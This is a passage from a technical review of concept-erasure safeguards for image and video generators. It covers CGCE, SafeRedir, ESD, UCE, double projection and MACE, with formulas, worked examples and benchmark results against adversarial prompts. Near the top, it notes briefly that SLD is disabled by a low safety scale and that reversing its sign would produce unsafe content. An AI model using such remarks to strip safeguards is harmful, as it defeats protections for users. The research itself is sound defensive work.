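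SLD works with any latent diffusion model that uses classifier-free guidance, which rules out FLUX in its usual form. SAFREE has been tested on more models, five image and video generators in total. It needs access to the token vectors and must recompute the unsafe subspace for each text encoder, which only requires encoding the list of unsafe concepts again. Neither method is well suited to a generator that has already unlearned the concept, even if its architecture is unchanged.

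SLD and SAFREE are both easy to detach. In Hugging Face's version of SLD, a safety scale below 1 disables the guidance. Both methods also combine with other measures, such as filtered training data in the case of SLD, or DSC. There seems to be some demand for switching safeguards off. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's image generator produced, apparently without restriction, pictures that Stable Diffusion's standard output filter would have withheld. They also warned that reversing the sign of SLD's safety term would make it a tool for deliberately producing unsafe content.

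## Correcting the prompt's embedding with CGCE and SafeRedir

Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure (CGCE), by Nguyen and Patel, places a trained detector between the text encoder and the generator. Unlike SAFREE, CGCE classifies the prompt as a whole, and it corrects the embedding only when the detector flags the prompt as unsafe. In *SafeRedir* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues train a larger module that also takes the partly generated image as input. Both methods leave the base weights unchanged, and both depend on how well the detector separates unsafe requests from harmless ones.

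### Training a classifier on pairs of prompts

CGCE needs no images for training. For each concept, Nguyen and Patel had language models write 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept. One pair is "A woman cooking in the kitchen" and "A nude woman cooking in the kitchen". Since the kitchen appears in both prompts, the classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. For Van Gogh's style, some of the safe prompts name another painter, such as Picasso or Rembrandt, so the classifier also learns to distinguish between painters.

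Removing explicit words from a prompt does not always make it safe. *TEA* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts through the text encoder, gives the example of "a woman taking a bath", which has no explicit words but is still associated with nudity. A classifier trained to label this prompt safe may let it through, and the generator may still draw a nude. But the problem need not be serious, since the attack success rate in *TEA* stayed at or below 4% on three benchmarks with safe prompts made only by deletion and light rewording.

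CGCE's classifier takes the prompt's embedding $E$, with one vector per token, and the embedding $C$ of a few words for the concept. For nudity these are "sexual, nudity, sex, porn, naked". A cross-attention layer like those in the denoiser takes its queries from the prompt tokens and its keys and values from the concept tokens. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that prompt token $i$ gives to concept token $j$, the importance of token $i$ is its largest weight:

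$$s_i = \max_j A_{ij}$$

In the kitchen example, "nude" should receive the highest importance. The classifier averages the outputs of the attention layer, giving more weight to important tokens. A small network then turns the average into a probability $f$ that the prompt contains the concept.

Training took 440 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about 4,500 for ESD, which fine-tunes the generator. The classifier for Stable Diffusion v1.4 has half a million parameters, while the text encoder it works with has 400 million.

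### Lowering the score step by step

If $f$ is at most 0.5, the embedding goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise the program changes the embedding until the classifier no longer detects the concept. The gradient $\nabla_E f$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the program moves the opposite way:

$$g = s \odot \nabla_E f(E, C), \qquad E \leftarrow E - \eta\,\frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\,g$$

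It repeats this until the score falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed number of steps. Multiplying by $s$ concentrates the change on the tokens most closely related to the concept. When Nguyen and Patel left this factor out, the attack success rate on the P4D prompts rose from 4.4% to 7.0%.

The fraction $g/\lVert g \rVert$ has length 1, so every step is $\eta$ times as long as the embedding, however steep the gradient is. For example, the two-number embedding (3, 4) has length 5. If the gradient points along the second number, a step with $\eta = 0.15$, the value for Van Gogh's style, has length 0.75 and leads to (3, 3.25). With $\eta = 1$, the value for nudity, the step is as long as the embedding itself and leads to (3, −1).

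Larger steps make the method safer, but the pictures match harmless prompts less closely. At $\eta = 0.1$, 20.2% of the P4D prompts still produced nudity, and the CLIP score on COCO captions was 31.30. At $\eta = 1.0$ the figures were 4.4% and 31.03, and at $\eta = 1.5$ they were 1.1% and 30.64.

Nguyen and Patel compared CGCE with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives attack success rates for nudity, with the CLIP score in the last column. STEREO, like MACE, changes the model's weights by training.

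| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.4% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 97.2% | 31.31 |
| SLD, Max | 15.7% | 64.2% | 35.6% | 21.8% | 29.20 |
| SAFREE | 12.4% | 74.7% | 44.7% | 81.0% | 30.69 |
| MACE | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 66.2% | 29.33 |
| STEREO | 0.8% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 28.2% | 30.16 |
| CGCE | 4.6% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 27.5% | 31.03 |

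CGCE does well on both safety and prompt agreement, although STEREO was safer on I2P and SLD was safer on UnlearnDiffAtk. It also adds little delay, taking 2.76 seconds per picture compared with 4.02 for SAFREE. The individual rates are less reliable than the ranking, because SAFREE let through 74.7% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts in this comparison but only 11.4% in Yoon and colleagues' own test on the same base model.

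### What false alarms cost

With CLIP as the text encoder, the classifier detected 99.22% of more than 3,000 nudity prompts but also flagged 7.18% of harmless COCO captions. With T5-XXL, a larger encoder that several newer generators use, it detected 99.71% of the prompts and wrongly flagged 11.32% of the captions.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 ask for nudity. The CLIP classifier would catch about 99 of these and flag some 710 harmless ones, so seven out of eight corrections would be mistakes. With T5, about eleven out of twelve would be mistakes. The actual shares may differ because real users don't write like COCO's captions, but most flagged requests will be harmless wherever unsafe requests are rare.

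A user whose prompt triggers a false alarm gets a picture made from an altered embedding rather than a refusal. Nguyen and Patel call the effect negligible and show examples in which the picture stays close to the original. Their averages suggest a larger effect, with the CLIP score on COCO falling by 0.28, from 31.31 to 31.03. Since unflagged captions produce the same pictures as before, the 7.18% of captions that were flagged must account for nearly the whole drop, an average of about $0.28/0.0718 \approx 3.9$ points each. If the flagged captions started at the overall average, their score fell to around 27.4, well below SLD's average at its strongest setting. The size of the change may vary widely between pictures.

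The false alarms, and the damage they cause, are probably also concentrated on particular subjects. For example, a caption about people on a beach seems more likely to trigger a nudity detector than one about a parked bus.

The results are much better for artistic style. When Van Gogh was the target, pictures in the other painters' styles were identical to the originals (0.00 on LPIPS, compared with 0.38 for SAFREE), and the CLIP score on COCO stayed at 31.31. Evidently the classifier seldom mistakes another painter's work or an everyday scene for a Van Gogh.

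### Erasing several concepts at once

To block several concepts, an operator trains one classifier for each and adds up their gradients:

$$G = \sum_{l} \frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l \rVert}, \qquad E \leftarrow E - \eta\,\frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}\,G$$

Only the classifiers that currently detect their concept contribute to the sum. Scaling each gradient to length 1 gives them equal influence, but the total step length doesn't increase, so the concepts have to share it. If two gradients are perpendicular, each concept gets 71% of a full step. If they partly conflict, each gets less. For example, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) add up to (0.4, 0.8), which moves the embedding 45% of a full step along each gradient. Further steps can make up for this, up to the fixed limit.

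Nguyen and Patel tested the sum on FLUX with 100 prompts that each asked for nudity, Van Gogh's style and a church. Nudity fell from 77% of pictures to 15%, the style from 86% to 7%, and churches from 45% to 14%. In their FLUX tests with nudity alone, the nudity rate never exceeded 8.1%. Those tests used different prompts, so sharing the step may not be the reason for the higher rate.

A larger test used 100 classifiers to erase 100 artists and measured the effect on 100 others that the model was supposed to keep. CLIP scores fell from 29.63 to 21.17 for the erased artists and from 28.90 to 27.92 for the retained ones. MACE erased slightly less (22.59) and preserved more (28.58). Each additional classifier also adds false alarms. If each of 100 classifiers independently flagged 1% of harmless prompts, 63% of those prompts would trigger at least one.

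### One classifier for each text encoder

CGCE's classifier takes only the text embedding as input, so it can be used with every generator that has the same encoder. Five classifiers were enough for the eight generators in the experiments. The one for T5-XXL works with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and two versions of the video generator CogVideoX. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use a CLIP encoder, which needs its own classifier.

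However, the encoders must match exactly. Nguyen and Patel write that one CLIP classifier can protect both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1. But Liu and colleagues note that version 2 has embeddings of a different size, and that their module would need retraining for version 2's encoder. The same should apply to a CGCE classifier.

On the newer image generators, CGCE reduced nudity far more than SAFREE did. Switti and Infinity, the last two in the table, are autoregressive models, which build a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

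| Generator | I2P, unprotected | SAFREE | CGCE | Ring-A-Bell, unprotected | SAFREE | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 31.9% | 16.4% | 10.0% | 83.9% | 58.1% | 2.8% |
| FLUX | 38.6% | 37.8% | 8.1% | 97.2% | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| Switti | 17.7% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 9.1% |
| Infinity | 35.2% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 95.4% | 67.4% | 4.9% |

The difference is greatest on FLUX, where SAFREE has almost no effect. Nguyen and Patel attribute this to the lack of negative prompting, which SAFREE partly relies on.

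In video tests on a benchmark called Gen, CGCE reduced the share of unsafe frames from 59.9% to 6.5% for HunyuanVideo and from 36.4% to 3.0% for the larger CogVideoX. SAFREE left 29.8% and 23.6%. T2VU, an unlearning method designed for video, came closer to CGCE, with 9.2% and 10.6%. The share of unsafe frames understates the remaining risk for viewers, who may object to a clip with only a few of them.

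The classifier can be reused unchanged on another generator, but the step size $\eta$ has to be tuned for each one. Nguyen and Patel set it by experiment, from 0.5 for Infinity to 2.0 for Switti and CogVideoX, so an operator who adds a generator needs test prompts and time for tuning. They measured quality on COCO only for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Images from harmless prompts may well lose more quality on FLUX, where the T5 classifier raises more false alarms and each step is 1.5 times as long as the embedding.

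### SafeRedir reads the unfinished picture

On Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Infinity, the rates of unsafe images remaining after CGCE were highest for I2P, where many prompts contain no explicit word. Liu and colleagues give "a person near a bathtub" as an example of a prompt that sounds harmless but may lead to an unsafe image. The result can depend on the starting noise, which is not an input to a text classifier. SafeRedir's detector therefore uses the text embedding, the current latent $z_t$ and the timestep $t$, and makes a new decision as denoising proceeds.

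To find out what each input contributes, the team trained detectors on different combinations of inputs and tested them on explicit requests from IGMU and disguised ones from MMA-Diffusion. In the table, "average" is the detection rate over all denoising steps, while "any step" counts a success if the detector fires at least once.

| Inputs | IGMU, average | IGMU, any step | MMA, average | MMA, any step |
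|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 89.2% | 97.2% | 51.7% | 93.5% |
| Latent | 67.0% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 90.1% |
| Text and latent | 99.5% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 99.2% |
| Text, latent and timestep | 99.7% | 99.98% | 74.7% | 99.6% |

A detector that uses only the text does poorly on MMA prompts because their unusual wording hides their meaning. A detector that uses only the latent is right about half the time in the early steps, which is no better than chance, because the latent is still almost pure noise. By the time a body is recognisable, much of the picture has already formed and a correction comes late. The text provides evidence from the start, the latent adds more as the picture forms, and the timestep indicates how much noise the latent still contains.

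A detector that reads only a fixed text embedding should give the same answer at every step, so its two rates on MMA should be equal, but they are 51.7% and 93.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of unstable detection under manipulated prompts, which does not explain how the answer can change between steps.

SafeRedir starts correcting as soon as the detector fires, so the "any step" rate is the relevant one for unsafe prompts. But this rule also gives each harmless prompt up to fifty chances to cause a false alarm. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.2% per step, nearly one harmless prompt in ten would trigger a correction. Errors at neighbouring steps are surely related, which would lower the figure.

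### Shift, scale and mask

CGCE computes a new correction for each flagged prompt by following a gradient, whereas SafeRedir uses a trained module to predict the correction directly. Liu and colleagues trained the module on 600 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, which a language model wrote and people checked. In half of the pairs, the unsafe prompt is disguised. The safe version changes "naked" to "well-clothed", so the module learns to replace unsafe content rather than rely on deleting it. With two random seeds and fifty denoising steps per prompt, the pairs yield 120,000 training examples.

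For every token $i$ with vector $p_i$, the module predicts three things:

- the shift $\Delta_i$, a vector that gives the direction from the unsafe to the safe meaning;
- the scale $\alpha_i$, a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the correction;
- the mask $m_i$, also between 0 and 1, which limits the correction to the tokens responsible for the unsafe meaning.

The corrected token is

$$\hat{p}_i = p_i + a\,\alpha_i\,m_i\,\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\lVert p_i \rVert$$

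where $a$ is a setting for the overall strength, 1.5 for nudity and 2 for Van Gogh's style and churches. This is the version in the published algorithm. Another formula in the paper applies the mask before dividing by the length of the shift, but the division would then cancel any mask value above zero.

Suppose the scale is 0.6 for every token of "a naked woman on a beach", and the mask is 0.9 for "naked" and 0.05 for "beach". The vector for "naked" moves by $1.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of its own length, and the vector for "beach" by 0.045. The denoiser then uses the corrected embedding for a set number of steps before the detector checks again, so that the program doesn't switch back and forth between two versions of the prompt.

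During training, the target for the shift is the difference between the safe and the unsafe embedding. The mask's target is 1 for tokens whose two versions differ clearly (cosine similarity below 0.8) and 0 for the rest. The scale has no target of its own; the module learns it by bringing the corrected embedding as close as possible to the safe one.

The scale was essential for preserving the rest of the picture. Without it, the forgetting rate for nudity was 99.87%, but a person appeared in only 5.8% of the pictures that should have shown one. With the complete module, the forgetting rate was 99.84% and a person appeared in 95.6% of those pictures, close to the unprotected model's 96.6%. Without the latent as an input, the forgetting rate dropped to 52.2%.

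On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the forgetting rate was 97.0% for Van Gogh's style and 96.8% for churches. These tests used prompts that explicitly name the target. Prompts found by automated search still restored nudity in 9.38% of trials and Van Gogh's style in 50.16%.

These results don't establish whether SafeRedir or CGCE is safer, because the two papers report very different results for the same method. UCE, which edits the model's weights, let through 7.9% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in Nguyen and Patel's test and 38.7% in Liu and colleagues' test. The differences between SafeRedir and CGCE are much smaller. SafeRedir let through 0.7% of the I2P prompts and 1.7% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, against 4.6% and 1.9% for CGCE in the other paper.

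It is also harder to judge how much SafeRedir degrades images from harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues report picture quality on these prompts as scores rescaled between the worst and best methods compared. SafeRedir ranks first for nudity on that scale, but its rank does not show how much quality the generator has lost.

### Portability across related models

Liu and colleagues trained SafeRedir on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and attached it unchanged to six other generators. The table gives forgetting rates before and after attaching SafeRedir.

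| Generator | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 20.8% → 99.81% | 5.6% → 97.12% | 16.0% → 97.00% |
| Anything v3 | 32.0% → 99.57% | 62.4% → 97.34% | 16.8% → 95.60% |
| Dreamlike v1 | 17.2% → 99.84% | 23.1% → 96.44% | 7.0% → 94.80% |
| OpenJourney v1 | 15.3% → 99.89% | 7.9% → 97.40% | 13.4% → 95.40% |
| Realistic Vision v1.4 | 4.9% → 99.68% | 16.4% → 97.72% | 13.0% → 98.40% |
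| Waifu Diffusion v1.3 | 45.8% → 99.89% | 44.5% → 94.40% | 18.0% → 95.00% |

The rates after the transfer, from 94.40% to 99.89%, are about as high as on the original model. In some cases, the protection accounts for only part of the rate. Even without it, Anything v3 produced something else 62% of the time when asked for a Van Gogh.

This is useful to anyone who hosts many community versions of Stable Diffusion, since one 50 MB file can protect them all and adds less than 1.5% to the generation time. But it is weak evidence of general portability, because all six generators share the architecture of Stable Diffusion v1.4, with text embeddings and latents of the same shape. For version 2, an operator would have to produce new embeddings and latents from the prompt pairs and retrain the module. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to compatible variants of Stable Diffusion. CGCE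 works with more kinds of generator than SafeRedir because it does not use the latent, which differs between kinds of generator even when the text encoder is the same.

### SafeRedir on top of other unlearning methods

SafeRedir can also strengthen a generator that has already unlearned the unsafe concept because, unlike prompt-based guidance, it does not rely on the network's response to words for that concept. Liu and colleagues attached it to ten such models, and the success rates of I2P and MMA-Diffusion prompts for nudity fell in all ten. The table shows six of them, with the original model in the last row for comparison. ConceptPrune switches off selected parts of the denoiser, and AdvUnlearn and Safe-CLIP retrain the text encoder.

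| Existing method | I2P, alone | With SafeRedir | MMA, alone | With SafeRedir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| MACE | 4.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| RECE | 6.8% | 0.2% | 29.0% | 19.1% |
| UCE | 8.9% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 26.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 26.8% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 71.8% | 18.5% | 75.7% | 48.1% |
| None | – | 0.7% | – | 1.7% |

As the last row shows, SafeRedir on the original model was safer than most of the combinations. On I2P, only the combination with RECE was safer, and on MMA-Diffusion, only those with AdvUnlearn and MACE were. An operator who still has the original weights would therefore usually do better using SafeRedir alone. A likely reason is that the module learned from the original model's embeddings and latents, and a model with changed weights produces different ones, which the detector recognises less reliably.

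Combining SafeRedir with other methods helps some of them keep the harmless parts of a picture. Receler, which trains small erasing modules inside the denoiser, often removes the person along with the nudity. Adding SafeRedir raised the share of its pictures that still showed a person from 61% to 92%. That share fell slightly for AdvUnlearn and MACE.

### Who can attach these modules

SafeRedir leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and Liu and colleagues write that it requires no access to them. However, the module must read the text embedding and the latent during generation and replace the embedding that the cross-attention layers receive. CGCE only needs to read and replace the embedding once, before generation starts. A closed service such as Midjourney normally takes a written prompt and returns a finished picture, so an outside customer cannot attach either module, though the company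 that runs the service could install both.

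## Editing the weights of a finished model

When a developer publishes a generator's weights, users can remove a filter or a detachable module, but a change to the weights themselves comes with every copy of the model. The earliest changes of this kind were short rounds of further training, which are plug-and-play only in the weak sense that nobody has to repeat the original training run. Later methods compute the new weights directly from an equation.

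### Short retraining, from GANs to Stable Diffusion

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector, called the latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones.

In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) resumed a GAN's training but taught the discriminator to reject a chosen set of undesirable images as well as the generator's own output, so the generator had to avoid those images to fool it. They proved that the ideal generator reproduces the training distribution without the undesirable part, though actual training may not reach this ideal.

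They also gave a simple example of why deleting data is not enough. Suppose a model can only fit bell curves, its training data follow the standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.5, about 13% of the data, are undesirable. If the developer deletes these values and fits the curve again, it becomes narrower. But even with plenty of data, it puts about 4% of its samples beyond ±1.5, because a bell curve has no cut-off.

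In *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did aim at deletion, trying to make a GAN forget particular training images or a whole class of them. The latent code that used to produce a forgotten image must still produce something, so they trained the generator to produce a substitute similar to the images from neighbouring codes. They also trained the discriminator to give the forgotten image a fixed low score. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this was up to 185 times faster than retraining, and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, up to 284 times faster. The images in both datasets are only about thirty pixels wide.

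Neither approach suits a developer who wants to remove one feature, such as beards, and no longer has the training data. *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2024) describes a method for this case. A user marks generated pictures that show the feature, and the average latent code of the marked pictures minus the average of the rest gives a direction for "beard". The developer then trains the generator to match the output of a frozen copy of the original. If a code has the feature, the copy receives that code moved back along the beard direction; otherwise, both receive the same code.

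In StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, the share of pictures with a beard fell from 22.0% to 1.4%, while FID rose from 20.9 to 25.1. On an older GAN, Moon and colleagues compared the edited model with one retrained without bearded faces. Both produced beards in 1.0% of pictures, down from 3.0% for the original model, and had almost the same FID.

ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), applies a similar idea to Stable Diffusion. A frozen copy $\epsilon_0$ of the denoising network again supplies the targets, and the operator needs only the name of the concept. With $c$ for the concept's text embedding, the training objective, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives it, is

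$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \bigl(\epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing)]\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The bracket with $\eta$ is the concept's contribution to the noise estimate, and the minus sign in front reverses it. For example, if the frozen copy's estimate for one number in the latent is 0.10 without a prompt and 0.70 with "nudity", the edited network learns to give $0.10 - 0.60 = -0.50$ for "nudity" at $\eta = 1$. Assuming the estimate without a prompt stays the same, classifier-free guidance at a scale of 7.5 then turns this into −4.40, compared with 4.60 for the original network. Safe Latent Diffusion performs a similar subtraction at every sampling step, whereas ESD trains it into the weights.

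ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and is suited to removing an artist's style, which should disappear when a prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes all the other layers and is suited to removing nudity, which should disappear whatever the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* used 1,000 training steps to remove styles.

One weakness of ESD, as *CRCE* (2025) points out, is that its objective contains nothing about other concepts. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased French horns with ESD-u in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), a classifier's accuracy on the model's images of nine other kinds of object fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Their own method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), has a separate term for what the model should keep.

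### Unified Concept Editing

UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Write $W_0$ for one of these matrices before the edit and $W$ for the same matrix afterwards. The operator makes two lists. The first pairs each concept to erase, $c_i$, with a replacement $a_i$. An artist's name might go with "art", and "nudity" with the empty prompt. The second lists the concepts to keep, $p_j$. The new matrix should minimise

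$$L(W) = \sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_0 a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W p_j - W_0 p_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small if each erased concept now produces what its replacement used to produce, and the second is small if each kept concept produces what it did before.

Since $L$ is quadratic in $W$, it is at its minimum where its derivative is zero:

$$2\sum_i (W c_i - W_0 a_i)\,c_i^{T} + 2\sum_j (W p_j - W_0 p_j)\,p_j^{T} = 0$$

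Moving everything without $W$ to the right gives

$$W\Bigl(\sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j p_j p_j^{T}\Bigr) = \sum_i W_0 a_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j W_0 p_j p_j^{T}$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_i W_0 a_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j W_0 p_j p_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j p_j p_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the two lists together contain as many independent vectors as an embedding has entries, and short lists contain too few. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add artificial concepts to the list of concepts to keep, each a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Together they add a multiple of the identity matrix to the bracket, which makes it invertible. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE to return matrices with many zeros, treats this addition as a third term of the objective.

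If an operator lists only the artificial concepts, UCE reduces to TIME, an earlier method for changing a generator's defaults, such as drawing roses as red. TIME resists all changes to the matrix equally, so it cannot specially protect a concept close to the target.

### What happens to a concept that nobody listed

A case with two-number embeddings shows how an edit spreads. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that every concept initially produces itself. The operator wants to send $c = (1, 0)$ to $a = (0, 1)$ and to keep $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Without the artificial concepts, the formula gives

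$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix does exactly what the operator asked. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) where it was.

Now take a neighbour that is on neither list, $n = (0.8, 0.6)$. The new matrix turns it into

$$W n = (0.75 \times 0.6,\;\; 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6) = (0.45,\; 0.95)$$

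The neighbour moves even though it is more similar to the kept concept (cosine 0.96) than to the erased one (0.80). It is a sum of the two, $n = 0.35\,c + 0.75\,p$, where $c$ is the erased concept and $p$ is the kept one. A matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so the $p$ part stays fixed and the $c$ part moves the neighbour by 35% of the erased concept's shift. Any unlisted concept shifts in this way if part of it matches the erased concept and the kept concepts do not account for that part.

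Listing the neighbour would protect it but could harm something else. Suppose the operator keeps (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Then (0.6, 0.8) moves to (1.07, 0.33). It moves further than the neighbour did before, and towards the concept the operator wanted to erase.

### What UCE achieved in 2023

Gandikota and colleagues reported that an edit took less than a minute. To find out how many concepts UCE could handle, they erased some of 1,000 artists and listed the rest as concepts to keep. They then measured the quality of pictures generated from COCO captions unrelated to the artists, and used LPIPS to measure how much those pictures changed.

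| Artists erased | Artists on the keep list | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Erasing up to 100 artists changes the pictures but leaves them good, while erasing 500 severely degrades their quality. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a generator needs a critical mass of artists, but the keep list also shrinks as more artists are erased, so the table cannot separate the two causes. The keep list clearly matters, since even with only ten artists erased, it had to contain at least 500 artists before other, unlisted artists were almost unaffected.

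Erasing objects did not require a keep list. Erasing ten kinds of object one at a time cut a classifier's average accuracy on the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6% and left its accuracy on the other nine about the same. The ten include a church, a golf ball, a parachute and a fish, so few of them are close neighbours in the sense of the worked example.

UCE was weaker against nudity. On the I2P prompts, it removed 49% of the pictures with nudity, compared with 64% for ESD-u. An edit that redirects the word "nudity" probably has little effect on the many I2P prompts that don't contain the word.

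### Double projection

UCE met both conditions exactly in the worked example, but it has to compromise once the artificial concepts are included. If these concepts add the identity matrix at full weight, the target (1, 0) moves only about halfway, to (0.55, 0.45), and the kept concept moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.44, 0.96). *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proved more generally that a kept concept moves by at least a fixed fraction of the target's move if the two are correlated, in a sense that takes the whole list into account. The fraction is 37% in the example.

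Their method turns the protection of listed concepts from a goal into a condition. It looks only at changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W p_j = 0$ for every kept concept. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span all directions at right angles to the kept concepts, and let $x = U^{T} c$ be the part of the target that lies in those directions. The smallest change that sends the target to its replacement is

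$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0\,(a - c)\,x^{T}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,U^{T}$$

The edit has no effect on a kept concept, because $U^{T} p_j = 0$. It applies in full to the target, because $U^{T} c = x$ and $x^{T}x / \lVert x \rVert^2 = 1$.

The other projection determines the replacement. The operator can name several safe concepts instead of a single word such as "art", and the method uses the weighted sum of them that is closest to the target. This shortens $a - c$, which makes the change to the matrix smaller.

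The guarantee is exact for the listed concepts and every weighted sum of them, but it doesn't extend to other concepts. In the worked example, with (0, 1) as the replacement, double projection gives the same matrix as the plain formula, so the neighbour still ends up at (0.45, 0.95). But listing close relatives of the target leaves little of the target at right angles to the list. This makes $x$ short, and dividing by its squared length makes the change to the matrix large. If the target is itself a weighted sum of kept concepts, $x$ is zero and the method cannot erase it.

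Even listed concepts degrade slightly in practice. The encoder adds a vector for each token's position in the prompt and mixes in information from the other tokens, so "church" in the middle of a sentence has a different embedding from the one on the list, and the guarantee does not cover it. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this by editing the embedding layers of the text encoders, where the word vectors don't yet contain positions.

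The comparison between double projection and UCE used the same ten kinds of object and five painters' styles. FLUX is a flow-matching model, which predicts the direction from noise towards a picture instead of the noise itself. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy on the other concepts in the test, in percentage points.

| Test | Target, no edit | After UCE | After double projection | Loss with UCE | Loss with double projection |
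|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Double projection is better on every average and nearly as fast as UCE. On the same graphics card, its edit took 7.4 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds for UCE and 11.2 minutes for ESD. However, the results for UCE vary a good deal between papers. In this test, golf balls remained recognisable in 56% of pictures after UCE had erased them, but Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8%. The ten objects also have little in common, so the small losses are weak evidence of how an edit affects closely related, unlisted concepts, which are most at risk.

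### Many requests at once

*MACE* (2024) introduced a method for erasing large numbers of concepts, such as a hundred artists, by combining training with a closed-form edit. For each concept, it first trains a LoRA, a pair of thin matrices whose product adds a small correction to a weight matrix. It then solves an equation for a single set of weights that has the combined effect of all the corrections. MACE can erase different kinds of concept together, such as Bill Clinton's face and the artist Brent Heighton's style. It also works on a distilled generator that needs only four denoising steps.

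MACE handles up to 100 concepts, and Kim and Qi cite a later method, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000 edits at once. MACE is much slower than UCE because every concept needs its own training run. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that MACE's training depends on the denoising schedule of a diffusion model, so it cannot work on autoregressive generators.

### Requests that arrive one after another

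These numbers apply only when all the requests are there at the start. When requests come in one by one, editing the already edited model each time does far more damage. The twelve successive erasures that ruined Lee and colleagues' generator used fine-tuning methods that had worked well for a single concept. The generator kept much more of its ability when they went back to the original weights at each request and erased all the concepts so far together, but with this approach the training time grows with every request.

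The two procedures differed in how far the weights moved. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original ones $\theta_0$. Under successive edits it grew steeply, while under joint edits it hardly changed as the number of concepts increased. They explain the damage with a bound on how much the loss $L$ on retained concepts can change:

$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert \nabla L(\theta_0) \rVert\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert H \rVert\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

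Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the original weights. The bound implies that weights close to the original ones keep the model's abilities, but not that distant weights lose them, so the evidence linking distance to damage comes from the experiments. To reduce the damage, Lee and colleagues restrict each training step to directions perpendicular to concepts that resemble the target, and report a large improvement.

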